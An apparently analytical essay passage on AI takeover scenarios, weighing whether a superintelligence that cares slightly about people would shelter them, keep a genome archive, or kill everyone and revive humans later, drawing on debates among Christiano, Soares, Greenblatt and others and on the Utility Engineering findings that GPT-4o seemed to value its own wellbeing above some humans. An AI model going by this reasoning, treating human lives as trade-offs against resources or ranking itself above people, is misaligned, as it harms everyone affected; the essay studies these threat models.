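Revival would also take time. Children need about twenty years to become adults, and a population founded by 10,000 of them and growing two percent a year would take nearly 700 years to reach eight billion. Artificial wombs could make the population grow faster, but machines would then have to raise many more children.

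### Reviving people compared with sparing them

Chakrabarti (2025) suggests in *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to future AIs, that preserving humanity and its ecosystem might cost an AI less than destroying and later resurrecting them. He concedes that resurrection may be possible but expects it to be costly.

For a patient AI this is probably wrong, at least in terms of resources. The AI could revive people long after launching its first probes, so revival need not delay them. Suppose it then used a million watts for each of eight billion people for twenty years, ten thousand times what their bodies use. That would take 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's output during those years and 2 × 10⁻³¹ of the power that Ord estimates is available in the affectable universe. Delaying the launch by a month to shelter people at the start would lose far more, 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything the AI could reach.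 The revived people would need food and homes from then on, but so would people the AI had spared.

Chakrabarti's argument is stronger if the AI expects to want people soon. It would then have to build artificial wombs and nurseries while its industry was still small, when diverting power slows growth most. The AI would also lose less by sparing people if doing so caused no delay, for instance because it needed the time to improve its probes anyway.

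He is also writing about the whole biosphere, which is much harder to restore than one species. Biologists have named only about two million of an estimated nine million species, so the AI would have to find and sample most of them before destroying their habitats. Taking the planet itself apart would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. Putting it back together would release about as much energy as heat, enough to vaporise rock, so the AI would have to work very slowly or wait a very long time for the new Earth to cool. An AI that wanted people again would find it much easier to build them a habitat.

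Chakrabarti adds that revived humans would trust the AI much less than humans it had spared. An AI with effectively all power would have little need for their trust, unless it wanted something they could only give willingly. It could also hide what had happened, since children raised by its machines would know only the history it taught them.

His other reason for sparing people is that the AI may later discover a use for them. A genetic archive would preserve part of that option. The AI could make new humans and study or talk to them, but it could no longer question anyone who remembered the world before the takeover, and it would have lost every language and skill that nobody had recorded. Keeping a small population would preserve more. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a reply to the 2023 letter on which Chakrabarti based his own, accepts that some arguments for preservation are valid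 reasons to keep some humans, but not nearly as many as are alive today.

Keeping a few thousand people alive would also protect the AI against a mistake in the archive. Chakrabarti asks any AI determined to destroy the biosphere to first make sure it can restore it, which is a sensible precaution for an AI that thinks it might want people back. If revival failed because the archive lacked some chemical mark or microbe that nobody had known was important, the AI would learn this only after the last people who could have supplied it were dead.

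## Would an AI that cares a little pay even a tiny cost?

If moving everyone into shelters delayed a patient AI by a month, it would lose about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever reach. Whether an AI that cares only a little about people would accept that loss depends on how it weighs people against its other uses for those resources.

### Why "cheap" does not mean "done"

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The Earth receives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. Arnault would never miss that amount, but this doesn't lead him to send it to people. He could spend $77 on a cookie, and Yudkowsky, who is much less rich, could spend $77 on a Lego set, but each would do so because he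 wanted the item.

Handing out money at random would not help much either. Arnault could make about 2.2 billion gifts of $77.18, but there are far more things than that to spend $77.18 on, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

Yudkowsky answers people who expect superintelligences to leave humanity alone simply because the solar system is so large. He points out that if an AI wanted to keep people alive, that size would hardly matter, since a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth would be enough.

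The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* uses more everyday examples. Practically nobody keeps a pile of exactly forty-one stones at home, though almost anyone easily could. Most people also don't give the nearest anthill more food than it needs, though they could spare the sugar.

These arguments are convincing for an AI with no interest in people, but it is less clear what follows for an AI with a slight interest, which might still never get round to helping them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt argues that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work, partly because remembering and arranging them takes effort. He finds it plausible but unlikely that an AI would neglect people in this way, since an AI running a vast industrial expansion may be better placed to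 attend to small things.

### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Christiano argued to Soares in 2023 that AIs may well care enough about humans to give up a little for them. He defines kindness as caring whether existing weak creatures get what they want, and measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on them.

Christiano thinks humanity would collectively spend much more than a millionth of its resources on this kind of kindness. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is $100 million and a trillionth is only $100. People would together pay more than $100 a year for all sorts of odd purposes, such as helping aliens and treating fictional characters well. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, and by his estimate they are at least a million times kinder than the one-trillionth level he is asking about. He therefore finds it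 strange to be confident that AIs will fall below that level.

He also argues that messy preferences have many chances to include some kindness. Suppose an AI's preferences consist of a trillion separate drives of equal strength, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10¹²) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 percent

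and a single kind drive would give the AI a trillionth of kindness. If all the drives came from one source and were kind or unkind together, the chance would be one in a trillion. The result also depends heavily on the chance for each drive. If that were a thousand times smaller, the 63 percent would fall to about 0.1 percent.

Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. He concluded that AIs were very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano argued instead that if each of these factors adds a little kindness, then kindness doesn't depend on any one of them, and other minds will probably have some factors of their own. Developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward AIs for at least seeming kind. Humans evolved to be kind without anyone designing them to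 be, so Christiano doesn't think developers need to have solved alignment for an AI to end up slightly kind. He accepts that long training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

Christiano acknowledges that a single species that shows kindness is weak evidence, though he thinks it outweighs speculation about what minds are usually like. His $100 comparison has a different weakness, which is that someone who would give a dollar to help aliens has never had to give up a galaxy to do it.

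### What else the AI could do with the resources

Soares replied that he doubts even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If he could satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish for $5, he might do it. But he wouldn't if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship, because he would prefer that. He says an agent can easily avoid spending even a trillionth of its resources on something that is "right near something even better".

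Soares grants that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He disputes that a slight preference would lead an AI to set aside that share. Christiano imagines an AI that allots some of its resources to kindness and then looks for a good way to use them, whereas Soares imagines one that compares each possible use of its resources with every other, so that helping humans could always lose to something it prefers.

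### Budget-share caring and marginal caring

A simple model shows how much this difference matters. Suppose an AI has R units of resources. It spends x on its own project and y on humans, and gives these aims weights a and b, which add up to 1.

In the first version, the value of each aim grows with the logarithm of what the AI spends on it, so each doubling of the spending adds the same amount of value. The AI maximises

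a ln x + b ln y, with x + y = R

One more unit adds a/x if the AI spends it on the project and b/y if the AI spends it on humans. If either figure were higher, the AI could do better by moving resources towards it, so at the best split they are equal. That gives

x = aR and y = bR

Humans get the share b of whatever there is, however much that may be. This is budget-share caring.

In the second version, marginal caring, value is linear and the AI maximises ax + by. Each unit it spends on the project now adds a, and each unit it spends on humans adds b, no matter how many it has already spent. If a is larger, even if a is 0.51 and b is 0.49, the AI spends everything on the project and nothing on humans.

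An AI could also value resources for its project linearly and resources for humans logarithmically. It would then maximise x + k ln y and devote exactly k to humans, as long as it had that much. The table uses one billionth for b and one terawatt for k.

| Power the AI controls | Spent on humans if both aims are logarithmic | If both are linear | If only the concern for humans is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
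| 12 terawatts, roughly the scale of human industry today | 12 kilowatts | Nothing | 1 terawatt |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts | Nothing | 1 terawatt |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | Nothing | 1 terawatt |

In the top row, a billionth of the AI's income is twelve kilowatts, enough for the bodily needs of 120 people. If the AI's power doubled every year and it spent a billionth of each year's income on humans, it would need 26 years to reach the 800 gigawatts that eight billion bodies use. A share this small saves people only if the AI calculates it from all the resources it will ever have and spends some of it at the start. Greenblatt's estimates are shares of long-run resources, so they assume an AI that plans this way. In the bottom row, a billionth is about twenty galaxies.

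The share humans get also depends on how quickly extra resources lose value. If value grew with the square root of the resources used instead of the logarithm, the ratio of y to x would be (b/a)². With b at one billionth, humans would get 10⁻¹⁸ of the resources. That would be ample to feed everyone for as long as the AI lasted, but it would cover a delay of only about a sixth of a second.

### Saving people as a yes-or-no choice

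The AI mainly has to decide whether to accept the initial delay, because upkeep afterwards is negligible. The logarithm is a poor model of this choice because it falls without limit as the resources given to humans approach zero. An AI with exactly that preference would sacrifice nearly anything to avoid leaving humans with nothing, so it would care about them more than a little. A more realistic model gives human survival a fixed value H and compares it with what the AI loses by waiting.

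If the AI's main aim is linear, each extra galaxy is worth as much to it as the last. Waiting a month would lose it a quarter of a galaxy on average, so it should wait only if H, the value it places on having people around, is greater than that. A galaxy has around 100 billion stars, so H would have to exceed the value of whatever the AI could do with 25 billion stars.

If its main aim is logarithmic, losing a share f of its resources reduces their value by

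−ln(1 − f) ≈ f

and a month's delay is worthwhile if H is more than 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Doubling everything the AI owned would be worth ln 2, or 0.69. It would therefore save people if their survival mattered to it about one forty-billionth as much as doubling its resources.

Now suppose the AI discovers that it can reach ten times as many galaxies as it thought. Waiting a month would then lose it two and a half galaxies. The linear AI cares about the absolute amount lost, so it may now decide against saving anyone. The logarithmic AI cares about the fraction lost, which is as small as before, so its decision doesn't change.

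### Peaches, apples and galaxies

Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 20 percent that a small motive would fail to save people. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that small motives fail by default, and that an AI would need some extra mechanism to make them count. Even if saving the Earth used only a billionth of what an AI could reach, the commenter wrote, that could be a whole galaxy, which is extremely useful. The commenter compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. That shopper buys only peaches, rather than buying apples one percent of the time. A shopper who wanted some variety might buy their five favourite fruits and still never buy an apple if apples ranked tenth.

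Greenblatt answered that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. By slight caring he means caring enough to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources in the decisions one actually faces. He would call the attitude to apples a slight preference. He agreed that an AI might prefer to keep the Earth and still give it up for a galaxy, but he wouldn't count such an AI as caring enough. The agent he has in mind would still spend the billionth after learning that it was far richer than it had thought.

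This makes his argument valid but leaves open whether AIs will care in that way. The commenter thought caring in shares describes people and "parliaments of subagents" well, but not agents produced by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect reward, and success is usually measured as a sum of rewards, which is linear.

John Nash's model of bargaining gives the comparison with a parliament some mathematical support. In the model, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, each raised to a power that reflects that party's bargaining strength. If the parties are two drives within one AI, and each values resources linearly, this is the same as maximising a ln x + b ln y, where x and y are the resources each drive gets and a and b are their strengths. A bargain between linear drives can therefore give each a share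 of the budget. The bargain would have to last, though, and a drive with a billionth of the strength could do little if the others broke it.

Another critic found it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be as insensitive to scale as people are, and thought this trait would badly damage its general abilities. Greenblatt replied that a superintelligence could plausibly, though not certainly, have preferences that were not completely linear, and that those preferences might be very inhuman. In a later comment, he estimated about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. One part in ten billion would cover a delay of about six months.

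Yudkowsky's argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* favours the linear side. If training gives an AI a hundred different drives, he expects at least one to be so broad that the AI could always satisfy it slightly better by using more energy. He adds that even a contented AI might find that the easiest way to get enough was to build a successor that always wanted more. This makes it likely that the AI could use every galaxy to satisfy some drive, but whether it would devote them all to that drive again depends on how its drives combine.

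Diminishing returns are also awkward, because if an AI valued humans less the more of them there were anywhere, its decision to save the people on Earth could depend on obscure facts about cosmology. The same problem arises in a thought experiment about how much you would pay to save the last thousand elephants on Earth, and whether you would pay less if the universe were infinite and elephants kept forming by chance in very distant places.

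### The computation that a person displaces

Another commenter expected most AIs to choose a world with humans over an otherwise identical world without them, because humans appear so often in training data. But the AI would actually be choosing between a solar system with people in it and one more solar system full of computers.

To show the scale, the commenter assumed that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10³⁵ operations per second. A person weighing 80 kilograms might need a hundred times that weight in surroundings for a minimally comfortable life, so each second of one person's life would displace

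80 kg × 100 × 10³⁵ operations per second per kg ≈ 10³⁹ operations

The commenter estimated this at about three billion years of work for all existing computers, and concluded that people with biological bodies had no chance of surviving.

The assumed density is very generous. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a kilogram that erased a bit in every operation would give off 3 × 10¹⁴ watts and vaporise. To reach that density, the AI would need computers that erase almost nothing. If energy is the scarce resource instead of matter, a body's 100 watts would power roughly 3 × 10²² erasures a second, far fewer than 10³⁹.

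Both numbers are enormous, but neither would matter to an AI that cares about what share of its resources it gives up. At eight tonnes per person, all eight billion people and their surroundings would take up about one part in 100 billion of the Earth's mass, however much the AI could compute with it. An AI that cares at the margin would compare anything it might keep with the computing it could do instead. On the commenter's figures, a 29-gram archive of everyone's genomes would displace about 3 × 10³³ operations a second. That is about two million billion times less than living people would displace, but the AI would still scrap the archive if it preferred the operations.

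### Motives that are not about the final arrangement of matter

Greenblatt's main answer is that an AI may not choose between arrangements of matter in this way. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up would have no reason to spare people just because they were using some of it first. But humans often have other motives. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He asked his critics to suppose that humans kept control of the future and met aliens who wanted to go on living on their planet. He then asked whether humans would do something as bad as killing the aliens just to turn the planet into computers.

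One participant replied with a thought experiment about a planet of conscious beings whose accepted morality tells them to build a superintelligence that will turn them all into paperclips, including their children. The participant predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention, and concluded that humans don't simply respect what other creatures want. That may be true, but people would intervene mainly to save the children. The example is little evidence that people would wipe out a harmless species for a small gain in resources.

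A motive of this kind could also change as the AI thought about it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Christiano that, after enough reflection, he might see no reason to favour the beings alive in 2022 over others that could exist instead. He expects reflection to change an AI's idea of kindness in a similar way. Christiano doubts that humans would give up 99 percent of their kindness towards existing creatures on reflection, and he thinks that treating existing and merely possible beings alike is rare outside utilitarianism.

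An AI might also keep the motive but find a way around it. In the discussion of *Foom and doom 2*, a post on why alignment is technically hard, a participant compares preferences that aren't about outcomes to disgust at picking up insects. You may keep your disgust and get somebody else to pick them up, or you might want to get rid of it if it interfered with your other goals. Most people's refusal to murder is sturdier because they also want others not to suffer and die. An AI averse only to doing the killing itself could build another machine without that aversion and leave the Earth to it.

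Greenblatt's answer therefore works best for an AI that wants the people who exist now to keep living and also objects to killing them. Such an AI would have a reason not to look for a way around its aversion to killing. It would also have to care more about people than an AI with only one of these motives.

### Many small concerns at once

An AI that cares slightly about humans probably cares slightly about other things too. A commenter who discussed this with Greenblatt pointed out that the AI might care as much or more about a practically endless number of other things. If it divided its resources equally among a trillion concerns, each would get a trillionth, enough to cover a delay of less than two days.

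This limits how much messy preferences can support Christiano's argument. In the earlier example, each drive had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind. Splitting the AI's preferences into more drives makes it more likely that at least one will be kind, but each drive will be weaker. On average, kind drives hold a trillionth of the total weight, however many drives there are.

Still, if the AI divides its resources among the things it cares about, only an extraordinary number of other concerns could crowd people out. If it delayed its expansion by a month for each of a billion concerns, one after another, it would wait 83 million years and lose only about 1.7 percent of the affectable universe. Some concerns could share a month, since a pause that protected people could also protect forests or old cities.

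Conflict between the concerns is more dangerous. The commenter with the peaches asked why an AI that acted on small motives would act only on the one people hope for. It might also weakly want to make the Earth as beautiful as possible, maximise obedience to the law or create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant, and pursuing any of these hard enough could kill everyone. Greenblatt replied that the AI could keep people alive using few resources while doing something else that destroyed the Earth. Shelters would resolve many of these conflicts, because a wish about the planet needn't involve the people who used to live on it, but they wouldn't help if a rival wish concerned the people themselves.

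### AIs that do not weigh costs this way

All these calculations assume an AI that works out what it wants and then does it. Levin doubts that a rogue AI would measure its losses in galaxies. He thinks AIs that defy people today usually do so because they have slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or openly malicious persona. He thinks a more powerful AI could likewise turn to killing everyone, even at great risk to itself, after a discovery upset its picture of the world.

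An AI could also fail to act on a mild preference because it kept reconsidering. The commenter who mentioned peaches described a model that picks among its options at random, with better-liked options more likely to be picked. Suppose it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing to preserve the Earth if that took a single step. If preserving the Earth took three steps, and the AI chose again at each one with the same odds, the chance would fall to one in a billion.

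A superintelligence would probably plan better than that. But if its concern for people wavered, living people would be in more danger than an archive, because they would need the AI to keep supplying air and food, while a glass disc of genomes could survive a very long period of neglect.

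## If it pays, would it want living people or would genomes satisfy it?

An AI that would give something up for humans still has to choose what to keep. A genetic archive takes far fewer resources than a living population, so an AI that valued the two equally would store genomes. If it valued living people more, it would have to decide whether the difference in value justified the extra resources.

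### The extra-value test

Let V be the largest share of its resources that the AI would give up to have something, and C the share it would actually have to give up. The AI does better with living people than with an archive if

V(people) − V(archive) > C(people) − C(archive)

V(people) must also be greater than C(people), or the AI would do better to keep nothing.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose keeping people alive uses 10⁻⁹ of the AI's resources, the most that Greenblatt expects for an intact Earth. Suppose keeping an archive uses 10⁻²⁰, the share a patient AI would lose by waiting less than two thousandths of a second, and the AI values an archive a tenth as much as living people. V(people) is how strongly the AI cares, and the middle columns show value minus the share of resources used.

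| Strength of caring | Living people | Archive | What the AI keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | +10⁻⁶ | +10⁻⁷ | Living people |
| 10⁻¹² | −10⁻⁹ | +10⁻¹³ | An archive |
| 10⁻²² | −10⁻⁹ | −10⁻²⁰ | Nothing |

The difference in resources would by itself lead the AI to choose the archive only if, roughly, it cared enough to give up what storage requires but not what living people require. An AI in the top row would be willing to support either. Choosing living people would take extra resources equal to a thousandth of what it would be willing to give up, so it would choose the archive only if it found stored genomes more than 99.9 percent as good as living people.

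The chance that an AI would care enough to store genomes but not enough to keep living people depends on how likely each level of caring is, and nobody knows that. The table shows this chance under four different assumptions, all for AIs that care at least a little.

| Assumed spread of caring | Nothing | Archive | Living people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each power of ten from 10⁻³⁰ to 1 equally likely | 33% | 37% | 30% |
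| Each power of ten from 10⁻¹² to 1 equally likely | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| A bell curve over powers of ten, centred on 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of three powers | About 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Each amount from zero to one thousandth equally likely | About 0% | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

Spreading the chances evenly over powers of ten seems natural for someone who has no idea how strongly the superintelligence cares, but the lower limit is arbitrary. Setting it to 10⁻⁶⁰ in the first row would halve the chance of a living population to 15 percent and reduce the chance of an archive to 18 percent.

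How much the AI would give up for each option matters too. If sheltering everyone delayed it by a month and copying the existing genome databases delayed it by a second, the two would differ by about six and a half powers of ten instead of eleven. For brain scans there may be hardly any difference, since Greenblatt thinks scanning everyone would take about as long as moving them into shelters.

### The case for cold storage

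A LessWrong commenter made the clearest argument for storage, in reply to a post on why AIs might save humans. The commenter argued that a matrioshka brain, a computer made of nested shells around a star, would lose little by wiping out humanity if it kept records of people's genomes and connectomes (maps of the connections between a brain's nerve cells). The records would take up a few yottabytes in cold storage, and the AI could use them to recreate people if it ever needed them. The commenter compared this to wiping out bacteria, which loses nothing if someone can reinvent whatever the bacteria might have provided.

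Three yottabytes shared among eight billion people would be about 375 terabytes each. That is hundreds of thousands of times the size of a genome, so nearly all of this archive would describe brains.

The argument is convincing for an AI that values humans for what they might provide. Such an AI wants information and the option of making people later, and storage supplies most of both. The argument doesn't work for an AI that wants people to go on living, because neither a stored connectome nor a stored genome is a living person.

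The post's author replied that a young AI would find brain scanning expensive, so it might have to keep people alive until it was richer, when it would have less use for their atoms. The commenter answered that freezing brains or preserving them chemically should cost far less than housing people in space. That is probably true, but preservation would not shorten the time needed to reach everyone.

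Another commenter took the opposite view in 2024, in a discussion of how Soares's institute describes the risk. The commenter thought that, for an AI able to use the resources of the reachable universe, the extra resources needed to keep people rather than copies of them would be practically zero. A whim strong enough to make the AI save brain states should therefore also make it keep people physically alive, especially since people strongly prefer that.

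This works for an AI willing to give up far more resources than it takes to keep people alive. Under the illustrative figures, an AI that would give up a trillionth of its resources would still save copies and let people die. Christiano noticed the same limit, telling Soares that the possibility of storing people instead of sparing them is important if the AI's kindness is a trillionth, but that he doesn't think humans have to die at all if it is a billionth.

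People's preference for staying alive gives the AI a reason to keep them alive only if it cares what people prefer. That preference would make no difference to an AI that wanted a complete record of the human genome.

### What about humans does it care about?

When the AI can afford either option, its choice depends on how much of what it values an archive can supply.

| What the AI cares about | Least demanding way to satisfy it | Would stored genomes do? |
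|---|---|---|
| The wishes of existing people | Keep them alive, on terms they accept | No |
| Their boundaries | Leave them alone and protect them | No |
| The species | A small breeding population, or later revival | Perhaps |
| Genetic diversity | A sample of several thousand genomes | Yes |
| A historical record | Brain scans, documents and genomes | In part |
| An improved version of humans | New beings based on humans | Only as raw material |

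Most people want to go on living, and a genetic archive would satisfy almost none of their wishes. Someone who had paid to have their brain frozen might accept storage if the AI promised to revive them, but they would find a promise to grow a stranger from their genome much less attractive. People also want to keep their homes, their families and the outdoors, so an AI that took their wishes seriously would have reason to provide more than a shelter. One commenter argued that the wish not to die, or at least not to die out, is so simple and deeply rooted that almost any measure of what people want would detect it.

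Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, doubts that preferences are the right place to start, because an agent that tries to satisfy them looks for ways to intervene. He would start with strict non-intervention. As a first approximation, the AI would treat a person and their surroundings as a closed computation, give it some computing power and let it run indefinitely. The harder problem is working out which outside influences a person can meet without being corrupted by them, which Nesov calls the problem of membranes, or boundaries.

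He adds in his essay that a superintelligence could aim not to coerce anyone. Existing things would then keep some autonomy because they already existed, even if the AI could create better things. He compares this to physics, which governs every detail of people's lives without coercing their will.

An AI with this aim would have a strong reason to spare the people alive now, and no reason to replace them with a child grown from a stored genome. It might not keep them in their bodies, though, because an emulation could also be a closed computation. Whether uploading someone crosses their boundary depends on how the AI defines that boundary. Nesov acknowledges that strict non-intervention is also dangerous, because people left entirely alone can still destroy themselves.

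Caring about the species is the least predictable case. An AI that wanted the human line never to break would need a living population, but ten thousand people in a shelter would be enough. An AI that only wanted humans to exist in the long run could kill everyone and recreate humans later. In a comment under his essay, Nesov describes how a sufficiently stingy superintelligence might do this. It could wait until humans were no longer inconvenient, grow new ones from genetic data, and raise them in a society of AIs pretending to be human, using internet archives to help restore the culture. He says this would kill everyone now living but preserve the future of humanity.

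Patience makes this outcome more likely. Suppose the AI values every year of humanity's existence equally, over ten billion years, and that killing everyone and reviving the species later leaves a gap of a thousand years. The gap loses only this share of the value:

10³ years / 10¹⁰ years = 10⁻⁷

Revival therefore supplies all but 10⁻⁷ of what the AI wants. If sparing people uses 10⁻⁹ of its resources, the AI should spare them only if its caring is greater than 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁷, or one hundredth. Even if sparing them only delayed the AI by a month, its caring would have to exceed about one part in 6,000. Weak caring is far below that level, so an AI could be fond of the species and still treat everyone alive as replaceable.

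Genetic diversity is the only thing the AI might value about humans that an archive would preserve almost completely. Living people would add little to a sample of 10,000 genomes except new mutations, which the AI could generate itself. Some humans also see value in such an archive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes two speakers who argued that AI could help life spread beyond Earth. In one version of this argument, AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, which would preserve something of humanity even if people on Earth died out.

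For an AI interested in history, genomes alone would be a poor record, and brain scans would be far better. Living people are useful witnesses, but they forget, change their stories and die, while a scan stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, also consider an AI that finds minds fascinating. They expect it to have better options than humans, since it could build minds it found more interesting. They can't rule out that an AI would keep records and occasionally run emulations of people in a controlled setting, or sell a copy to aliens. They don't consider any of this a happy ending.

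An AI might instead like humans in general and want to improve them. One commenter compared this to a person who loves their country's culture and, given the power to rewrite every detail of it, might produce something that its other admirers would find abhorrent. The commenter saw friendship as an exception, because most people would not rebuild their friends to suit their own tastes, but did not expect an AI to care about humans in that way. Another participant thought that even heavily optimised humans would probably still be people in the ways that matter, which would be some comfort about the future, though not for the people the AI replaced.

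An AI could also care about several of these things at once, but only the part of its caring that needs living people would give it a reason to use the extra resources required to keep them alive. If its total caring were 10⁻⁶ and nine tenths of that concerned genetic diversity, the remaining tenth would be 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the illustrative figure of 10⁻⁹ for keeping people alive. An AI with moderately weak caring would therefore spare people even if living people were a minor part of what it cared about. If its total caring were only 10⁻⁹, the same division would leave 10⁻¹⁰ for living people, which is below that figure, so the AI would keep only an archive.

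### Soares on "pseudokindness"

Christiano argues that an AI might be slightly kind, in the sense of caring a little about the wishes of existing people. Of the things a kind AI might care about, those wishes most clearly favour keeping people alive. Soares doubts that an AI's kindness would be directed at precisely those wishes. He renamed the idea "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word brought in too many human assumptions.

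His main objection is that there are many ways to satisfy a weak creature's preferences, and most of them go badly for the creature. An AI might use a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people might stay alive and well. He asked whether an AI that satisfied a baby's preferences would have the baby grow older. Adults are also inconsistent, so they might approve of each change the AI offered and still become something they would have rejected at the start.

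Soares thinks people would do best if the AI followed their coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what they would want if they knew more and thought for longer. He accepts that a superintelligence could work out what that was, but doubts it would care about that in particular rather than people's momentary wishes, their stated goals or what their behaviour seems to show they want.

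He sees the same problem in human kindness. As with his fish, he guesses that people would teach a young alien civilisation about friendship instead of just granting its wishes. He thinks an AI would probably influence weaker creatures too, but in other directions.

Christiano replied that an AI doesn't need to find anyone's extrapolated volition to avoid killing them. He gave the example of humans finding a weaker species that they have no reason to harm and whose members can say clearly what they want. Most people who wanted to help would ask the creatures, learn that they didn't want to die, and not kill them. If the creatures disliked one kind of help, people would try another. He added that genuine attempts to respect someone's preferences usually involve ideas like autonomy and self-determination. He allowed that some utilitarians might "help" in a way the creatures considered as bad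 as murder, but he thought this was unusual.

Another participant asked why the worst case wouldn't simply be to leave the aliens alone. Someone afraid of ruining the aliens' lives could refuse to give them any new power.

Christiano's argument is stronger on the narrow question of survival. A preference for staying alive is much easier to identify than a person's considered ideal of a good life, so an AI could notice the preference even if it got the ideal badly wrong. Soares's objection remains serious for what happens to people afterwards. During the discussion, Soares said he had become somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with arbitrary drives would keep existing people and warp them in a direction it preferred. He put the chance that such drives include preferences about existing creatures at one in a thousand or more.

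Warped people are still a living population, but some forms of pseudokindness would lead to an archive. A commenter in a later discussion pointed out that "a human's values" could mean momentary desires, goals stated after an hour's thought, or conclusions reached after long reflection. If the AI chose momentary desires, it might copy everyone's mental state, adjust the copies to a moment of bliss and keep them frozen there, which would be perfect treatment by its own standard.

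### Would kindness survive reflection?

Habryka expects reflection to change an AI's idea of kindness. He thinks the concept will stop being coherent as a mind grows more powerful and understands the world differently. He compares it to the belief that a continuous stream of consciousness is important, which may stop making sense once people can copy themselves and edit their memories. The concepts "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" might turn out to be confused too, and two minds that began with the same idea of kindness could reach very different conclusions.

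To illustrate this, he said that someone from an earlier age might have found it strange that future humans would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People stopped making offerings because they no longer believed anyone was there to receive them, not because they had become harsher, and many still enjoy the old stories.

Habryka expects that an AI that kept some concern for things like humans would prefer an exaggerated ideal to actual people. He speculates that a language model's ideal might be a mind far better suited to producing internet text than any human. He doubts that many such beings would count as human by his standards.

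Greenblatt took the objection to imply that humans, after enough reflection, would choose to end all human lives and use the resources for something else. He found that very implausible. He might let copies of himself end if that freed resources for something better, but only because he would agree to it. He expected he would still want to preserve people who did not want to stop existing, and that most humans and aliens would too. He added that many people will make trades or commitments before they finish reflecting, so their present preferences could have lasting influence even if further reflection would have led them to drop those preferences.

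Christiano thought Habryka was really making a claim about what humans would do if they thought for a long time, and that most people would be sceptical of it.

The comparison with gods is weaker than it looks, because people gave up offerings when they learned that the gods did not exist, and an AI won't learn that eight billion people don't exist, however long it reflects. Habryka's example of rats is better, because it is unclear what it means for a rat to want something. An AI might find human wants just as vague. But a person can say "don't kill me", and an AI would need an unusual theory of preferences to find that unclear.

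If Habryka is right that reflection is unpredictable, an AI that knows this about itself also has a reason to keep people alive while it thinks. It can turn living people into an archive later, but it can't get the same people back from their genomes. But this reason is only as strong as the AI's concern for people, and a patient AI would have to weigh it against losing about a quarter of a galaxy for each month of delay.

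### What language models seem to value

Researchers have tried to measure the values of existing AI systems. In Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, the method was to give 23 language models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and ask which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The team swapped the order of the options, repeated the questions and fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and some random variation σ(x). The chance that a language model prefers x to y is then

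P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ turns a difference in value into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula fitted larger models better, and the largest gave circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, less than one percent of the time.

The team used the fitted values to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. More reassuringly, larger models generally placed less value on power gained by physical force.

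The exchange rates came from curves in which value rises with the logarithm of the number of people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

With a curve like this, an AI could get much of the value it sees in humanity from a small population. If a single person counted as zero, ten thousand people would supply about 40 percent of the value of eight billion (ln(10⁴) / ln(8 × 10⁹)). The curve fits survey answers and may not describe any real decision on that scale, but an AI with such a curve could value human lives and still see little reason to wait for everyone to reach a shelter.

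The answers depend heavily on wording. A LessWrong reader who reran the released code found that GPT-4o-mini chose $30 over saving a stranger from a terminal illness 68 percent of the time. When asked to explain, the model seemed to be comparing two pieces of news rather than deciding whether the person would live. When the reader rewrote the question to state that the person would die if the model took the money, it chose to save the person more than 99.9 percent of the time. The paper's first author replied that GPT-4o-mini always saved the life when he tried the original question, but he agreed that the models had no single utility function. He also said that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

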